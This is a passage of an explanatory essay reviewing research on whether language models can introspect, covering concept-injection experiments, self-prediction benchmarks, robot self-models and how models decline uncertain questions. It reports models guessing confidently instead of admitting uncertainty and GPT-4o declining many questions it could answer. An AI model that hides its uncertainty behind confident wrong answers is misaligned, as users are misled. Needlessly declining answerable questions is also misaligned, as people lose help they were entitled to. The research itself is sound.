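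One kind of test fails the first condition. Researchers sort examples into groups by measuring a model's activity, show the model some of the examples with their labels, and ask it to label new ones. In one such test, the model has learned that the capital of France is Paris but is given a claim that it is Rome, and the label depends on how strongly its activity favours each answer. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers labelled 48 to 57% of the examples correctly, compared with 42 to 54% for the models. A model could therefore reach such scores without access to its own activity, though it might still have that access.

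Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text doesn't reveal whether an injection has taken place. But in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activity" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials with an unusual prompt and no injection. The prompt told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with sushi and had to bring it up in every response. This table shows how often three models reported an injection when their only other choice was to report none:

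| Model | Nothing unusual | Real injection | Unusual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after an unusual prompt as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had shown the same pattern as Claude in the original test, also falsely reported injections after unusual prompts. Four of the five open models often made this error, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection at all.

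The models still did badly when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. In one version, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified 40% of real injections and labeled another 38% as prompt manipulations. It labeled only 17% of unusual prompts as injections, so it may have been slightly sensitive to the difference, but the results varied widely between concepts.

These results seriously weaken the claim that open models recognise injections as such. Opus 4.1 might do better, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models from the original study because only Anthropic can alter their internal activity. A model could also recognise an unusual prompt just by reading it, without introspection, so some of the failures may reflect confusion about the task.

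Lindsey's own definition of introspection includes something close to the second condition, and he says he has only indirect evidence for it. Singh and colleagues agree that he didn't claim to have shown introspection in their strong sense. They object mainly to the stronger conclusion people may draw from a phrase like "introspective awareness".

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

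Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected 4 to 54% of injections but correctly named at most 14%. Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 32% and correctly named up to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama).

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong answers should have been related to that concept, as "toast" is to "bread". Instead, both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things.

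Qwen's wrong guesses appeared around the twelfth word of its answer, and its correct ones also came later, between about the fifteenth and the forty-third word, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected almost as many injections, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. The model probably detects something odd and starts guessing, while the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) also describes detection as far more reliable than identification.

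Some of the detection may not be real either. At many layers, Qwen with an injected pattern was as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been. Even at one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of its answers after a strong injection. It claimed to detect its own injections more often than this, so a bias towards yes doesn't explain all of its detections, though it may explain nearly all of them in smaller models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injecting a pattern into Llama-3.1-8B made yes more likely by almost exactly the same amount whatever the question.

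### Asking where the injection was

A bias towards answering yes can't help a model identify where an injection happened. Zou, Sun and colleagues (*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, 2026) gave three small models a text with ten labelled words and injected a pattern at one of them or at none. When there was an injection, the models named the right position 44 to 66% of the time, averaged over several ways of labelling the words, compared with 10% for guessing. When there was no injection, they correctly answered "none" 63 to 89% of the time. These figures exaggerate how well the models would do with typical concepts, because the researchers first selected the 300 concepts that worked best. But with random patterns of the same size, the models scored below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

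Zou and colleagues also traced how the models produced these answers. A language model has many components, called attention heads, that move information from one word to another. One group of heads influenced whether the model reported any injection, and one or two others helped select the position it reported. When Zou and colleagues made the position-selecting heads attend to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead.

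However, the location of an injection may be unusually easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activity at the end of the text. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model itself was right 11% of the time, which is chance. By the end of training, the model had reached 90%. Even on an untrained network, the classifier was right 37% of the time. An injection therefore leaves a trace that spreads through the network without any training, and the model only has to learn to use it, which requires much less than a general ability to inspect its own processing.

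### How a model detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey also worked on, examines how Gemma-3-27B detects injections. Some components, which the researchers call gates, normally push the model towards answering no. An injection activates a very large number of other components, each responding weakly to particular kinds of disturbance. Together these suppress the gates, and the model can then report the injection. When the researchers restored the gates' normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 40% to 10%.

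The ability to detect injections seems to come from a particular stage of training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, first showed the ability when developers trained it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Training on good answers alone didn't produce the ability.

Models may also be able to detect more than they report. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern of activity behind refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. A small trained adjustment raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms.

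These findings are strong evidence against the idea that injection merely makes a model say yes. They don't count against Singh and colleagues' explanation, because if models detect anything unusual, we would expect a mechanism that responds to many kinds of disturbance. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change in one's own activity *is* introspection, provided that the report depends on the change, doesn't go through the model's earlier output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. The disagreement is partly about what to call introspection. If it is defined broadly as reporting a state from access to it, detecting an injection counts. Whether any model represents its activity as its own remains open.

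### Predicting one's own behaviour

Felix Binder and colleagues tested self-knowledge by training one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information the other lacked.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, extended this approach to four tasks, without special training, in a test called Introspect-Bench. A model has to:

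- predict a particular word of its own answer, up to the tenth, without writing the answer first
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma it will choose after reasoning about it
- pick out which of five versions of a question led to an answer it gave
- write clues that let a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

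The models may have an advantage simply because each is more like itself than like any other model. Song and colleagues had examined similar results and found that models predict others better the more alike they are, with no further advantage when they predict themselves. Predicting a word of one's own answer also doesn't require representing one's own mind. A person can do it by silently starting to compose the answer, and a model may be able to do something similar within its layers.

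For ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate choices were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that it has access to its own long-term behaviour. But they also found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction made its attention spread more widely over the text, which they suspect leads to a more careful analysis. GPT-5.2's predictions may likewise have come from analysing the dilemma more carefully, without any access to its own behaviour.

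### Linking a report to its cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau tested whether a model's report and its behaviour have the same cause. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes. For example, if Samsa gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −20, a machine with a noise level of 0.3 and a price of 0.8 scores −46, and one with a noise level of 0.6 and a price of 0.1 scores −62, so he chooses the first. They showed the model only the choices, then asked it in a separate conversation to state the weights. The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense.

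The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true ones, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. They scored how much each part of a model's new training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for one task also did much more to reproduce the model's behaviour on the other. The two groups' results overlapped,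 so the method can't reliably show whether any single model's report is genuine.

This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can come from the same source as the behaviour it describes. It is weaker evidence of introspection, because the reports are about a character's tastes. A person who has learned that Samsa hates noise can use that fact to choose for him and to describe his tastes, without examining her own mind. Singh and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an earlier version of the experiment, in which the model might have recalled a stored fact about its preferences instead of monitoring how it made each decision.

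### What the controls leave standing

Some language models can report changes in their own activity that the text doesn't reveal, and a bias towards answering yes doesn't explain all of these reports. The controls support this only for certain models and artificial changes. The evidence that models can identify what someone has injected into their activity is much weaker, at least for the open models. No experiment has yet shown that a model represents its own states as its own, or that it can reliably explain its ordinary reasoning.

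None of these tests measures felt experience. Some of Opus 4.1's answers described emotional responses to an injection, but Lindsey's experiment couldn't check whether anything in the model corresponded to them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports an attempt to inject a "pain" state. The injection changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, it rarely reported the state more often than in matched control trials. A model's success or failure at reporting the state doesn't show whether it felt anything. Rosenthal's theory requires a thought about a thought, so on that theory evidence of second-order computation would matter more than accurate reports.

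## Whether self-knowledge makes a system more capable

Self-knowledge can be useful to a system whether or not it comes from introspection. A robot with a broken leg can plan its steps better if it has an accurate estimate of what is left of the leg, even if the estimate comes from a camera on the ceiling. To measure the benefit, researchers can add a self-model to a system, or alter one it already has, and compare the result with an otherwise similar system. A fair comparison is difficult because a self-model usually brings extra processing or training.

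### Robots that model their own bodies

Engineers usually write a robot's body model by hand, and it becomes wrong as soon as a part breaks. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape from the way its body tilted when it moved. The process had four steps:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. A program produces 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the readings.
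3. The program finds the movement on which the candidates disagree most, and the robot makes that movement next.
4. After 16 rounds, the program takes the most accurate candidate and uses it to plan a way of walking.

In the third step, the program works like a doctor who orders the test that best separates the possible diagnoses. When the robot lost the lower part of one leg, it repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter and switched to a different gait that still moved it forward.

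Choosing movements in this way produced the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random. After the damage, the average error in the estimated length of the broken leg was 2.2 centimetres, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the random versions. But all three versions had a self-model, so these figures show which way of learning one worked best, not how much having one helps.

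The evidence that a self-model helps comes from a separate comparison, in which 30 gaits planned with the model generally moved the robot forward and 30 random ones did not. A more demanding comparison would be with a robot that relearns to walk by trial and error, which Bongard's team said takes hundreds or thousands of physical tests. Their robot needed only 16 movements per run, but it also needed about 260,000 simulations. Most single runs produced an incorrect model of the robot's body, and the team planned its gaits with the best model from 30 runs.

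Engineers still choose between self-modelling and adjusting a robot's controls directly. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), self-modelling can handle very large changes to a robot's body, whereas direct adjustment often depends on the damaged robot still behaving much like a simulation of the intact one. An accurate self-model can also help a robot plan more than one task, such as walking and climbing, while a robot that has only relearned how to walk may have to start again when it needs to climb.

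Newer robots need less experimenting. The method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) lets a damaged robot walk with its usual gait, then compares its motion with simulations of probable kinds of damage. This avoids random movements, which could damage the robot further. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that can identify its own body among several by sending a command and detecting which one moves, much as a cleaner wrasse seems to test its reflection. The robot then builds a three-dimensional model of its body and uses it to reach for things and plan around obstacles.

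Self-models also bring new ways to fail. *Fast and Modular Whole-Body Lagrangian Dynamics of Legged Robots with Changing Morphology* (2025) points out that a neural-network body model needs retraining after damage, and until then the robot can't predict its own motion. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that robots that learn their shape from camera images are much worse at planning movements and recovering from damage when the images are blurred or noisy. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from its background restored nearly all of the lost performance.

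### Networks that predict their own activity

A neural network can also learn to predict its own internal activity. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained networks to do this while also training them to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs or judge whether film reviews were positive. The researchers compared these networks with ones that learned only the main task, and varied the weight given to self-prediction in training.

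Self-prediction made the networks simpler on both measures used, but it mostly didn't make them more accurate. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly on digits and photographs, and rose slightly on film reviews. When self-prediction was weighted heavily, the smallest digit networks largely failed to learn the digits, presumably because the extra task took up too much of their capacity.

Premakumar and colleagues think the networks became simpler because a simple network is easier to predict. Self-prediction is therefore an imperfect substitute for useful self-knowledge. A network could predict itself perfectly by keeping its activity constant, but it would then be useless for recognising anything.

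Being predictable may be more valuable in a group. Premakumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that modelled their own attention did modestly better alone and much better when they had to cooperate. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that an agent can use some of what it learns about its own attention to predict the attention of others. It also concludes from its tests that more complex networks aren't the reason such agents do better.

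*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found that predicting an agent's next internal state was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. That state also encodes the agent's surroundings, so the prediction is partly a model of the world. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network learns to predict how altering part of its structure will affect what it does. This self-knowledge is more specific, and closer to what a robot needs to know about a broken leg.

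### Self-monitoring in learning agents

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) reports one of the most direct tests. It gave simulated agents in a predator-and-prey world three extra modules to estimate the agent's confidence, predict the agent's own states and track how much time seemed to have passed. Merely training the modules alongside the agents' main task produced no significant benefit across 20 training runs.

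The researchers then connected the modules to the agent's decisions, so that its confidence, for example, affected how much it explored. This worked better than leaving them unconnected, with an effect size of 0.62, meaning that the difference between the two averages was 0.62 times the typical spread of results. A random run with the modules connected would outperform a random run without the connection about two times in three.

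Compared with agents that had no self-monitoring, however, the effect size was only 0.15. That means a self-monitoring agent would do better about 54% of the time, a difference that could easily arise by chance. An agent of the same size without the modules also did about as well. The experiment had too few runs to rule out a moderate benefit, and its worlds may have been too simple for self-doubt to be useful.

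Petrowski and Gašić (2026) report a clearer success in *Exploration Through Introspection*. Their agents moved around a grid and inferred from experience whether they were in a state resembling pain, and this estimate changed the reward they received for each step. These agents did significantly better than standard ones. But the estimate also gave them an extra reward signal, which could have helped even if it had not been about the agents themselves.

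### When it pays to decline a question

Language models can use self-knowledge in a simpler way, by declining questions they would probably get wrong. Whether this raises their score depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose two systems each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses the other 40 and gets 4 right, while the other declines them:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without a penalty | Score with a point lost per error |
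|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |
| Decliner | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The guesser is ahead only if a wrong answer costs less than a ninth of what a right answer earns.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested how well models decide whether to answer a question. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to decline. The probabilities it assigned to its answers were a good guide to its accuracy. When one of its right answers was compared with one of its wrong answers, the right one had the higher probability about 90% of the time.

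GPT-4o didn't make good use of this information. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%, but it declined more than half of them, including many it would have got right:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a point lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 63.7 | 36.3 | 0 | 27.4 |
| Could decline | 30.0 | 13.4 | 56.6 | 16.6 |
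| Estimate for good use of its confidence | 57 | 10 | 33 | 47 |

The bottom row assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, and that the model answers whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Under these assumptions, the information GPT-4o already had could have raised its score by about 20 points, but the way it declined to answer lowered its score by 11.

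GPT-4o was not told the penalty for a wrong answer. It was told to be cautious and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did. It was about as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was 77%, which would be sensible if the penalty were a little over three points. But it also declined many questions on which its confidence was higher, and answered many on which it was lower.

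Kumaran and colleagues also altered confidence directly in another model, Gemma 3 27B, with much the same method that Lindsey used to inject concepts. They took the difference between the model's activity when it was confident and when it wasn't, then added or subtracted that difference. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence and 7% at the highest.

This is strong evidence that the altered activity affects the decision, though the activity may partly represent a readiness to decline rather than doubt about the answer. If each error had lost a point, the model would have scored about 6 per 100 questions at the lowest confidence and 7 at the highest, because raising its confidence added many right answers but almost as many wrong ones. Raising or lowering a model's confidence on every question doesn't help it distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

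Declining to answer helps much more when someone else can take over. If an expert had correctly answered every question GPT-4o declined, 86.6% of the final answers would have been right, compared with 63.7% when it worked alone. In a later part of the study, declining meant asking a more knowledgeable model for advice, and the instructions set how confident a model had to be to answer for itself. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the required confidence reached 80%. It followed the rule much better after Kumaran and colleagues rephrased the instructions. A model's failure to seek help may therefore come from its instructions rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

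A model can also respond to doubt by checking its own answer. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) cites studies in which this often failed unless the model got outside feedback. Checking can fail because it may spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. If a model has 70 of 100 answers right, and checking corrects 9 wrong ones but spoils 14 right ones, it ends up with 65 right after using extra computation. A programmer's tests avoid this problem by showing which parts of the code fail.

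### Capable models that guess

More capable models don't necessarily guess less. One firm that compares AI models gives them 3,000 factual questions and publishes a guessing rate, which it calls the hallucination rate. This is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In the example of the two systems, the guesser's rate is 100% and the decliner's is zero. The firm's November report, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October report, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The firm also combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into an overall score:

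| Model | Overall score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

The most capable of the five models in the table guesses most, which shows that a system can be very capable while often failing to act on its own uncertainty and decline questions it can't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon is almost as capable and rarely guesses, so high capability doesn't require frequent guessing either. Five models are too few to establish a general trend between capability and guessing.

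A model that declined every question would score zero, so a low rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge. In early September the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The rate also depends on the questions. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% in September, before Artificial Analysis (2026) removed some questions, revised others and added new ones.

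The September results are a real counterpart to the example of the two systems. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Their guessing rates of 15% and 51% imply about 7.5 and 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. With one point deducted per wrong answer, they almost tied, at 42 and 43. With no penalty, GPT-6 Astra would lead by 13 points, and with a two-point penalty, Argon would lead by about 10.

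Training may also explain the high guessing rates. If developers reward right answers and treat "I don't know" as no better than a mistake, a model will learn to guess even when it has good information about how uncertain it is, as a student would in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Tests can encourage this. In the overall score, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* weights accuracy on the factual questions twice as heavily as not guessing, and many other tests count only right answers.

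A model's guessing rate can also change a lot without a loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without a drop in accuracy. This could reflect a change in what OpenAI rewarded or an improvement in the model's information about itself.

To separate these explanations, researchers could tell GPT-6.2 Astra that it loses several points for each wrong answer, then check whether it declines the questions it gets wrong when it has to answer. If it mostly declined those questions, it had the self-knowledge all along but had learned in training not to use it. If it declined questions it would have got right just as often, it would be more like Tom, whose confidence didn't indicate which of his answers were right.
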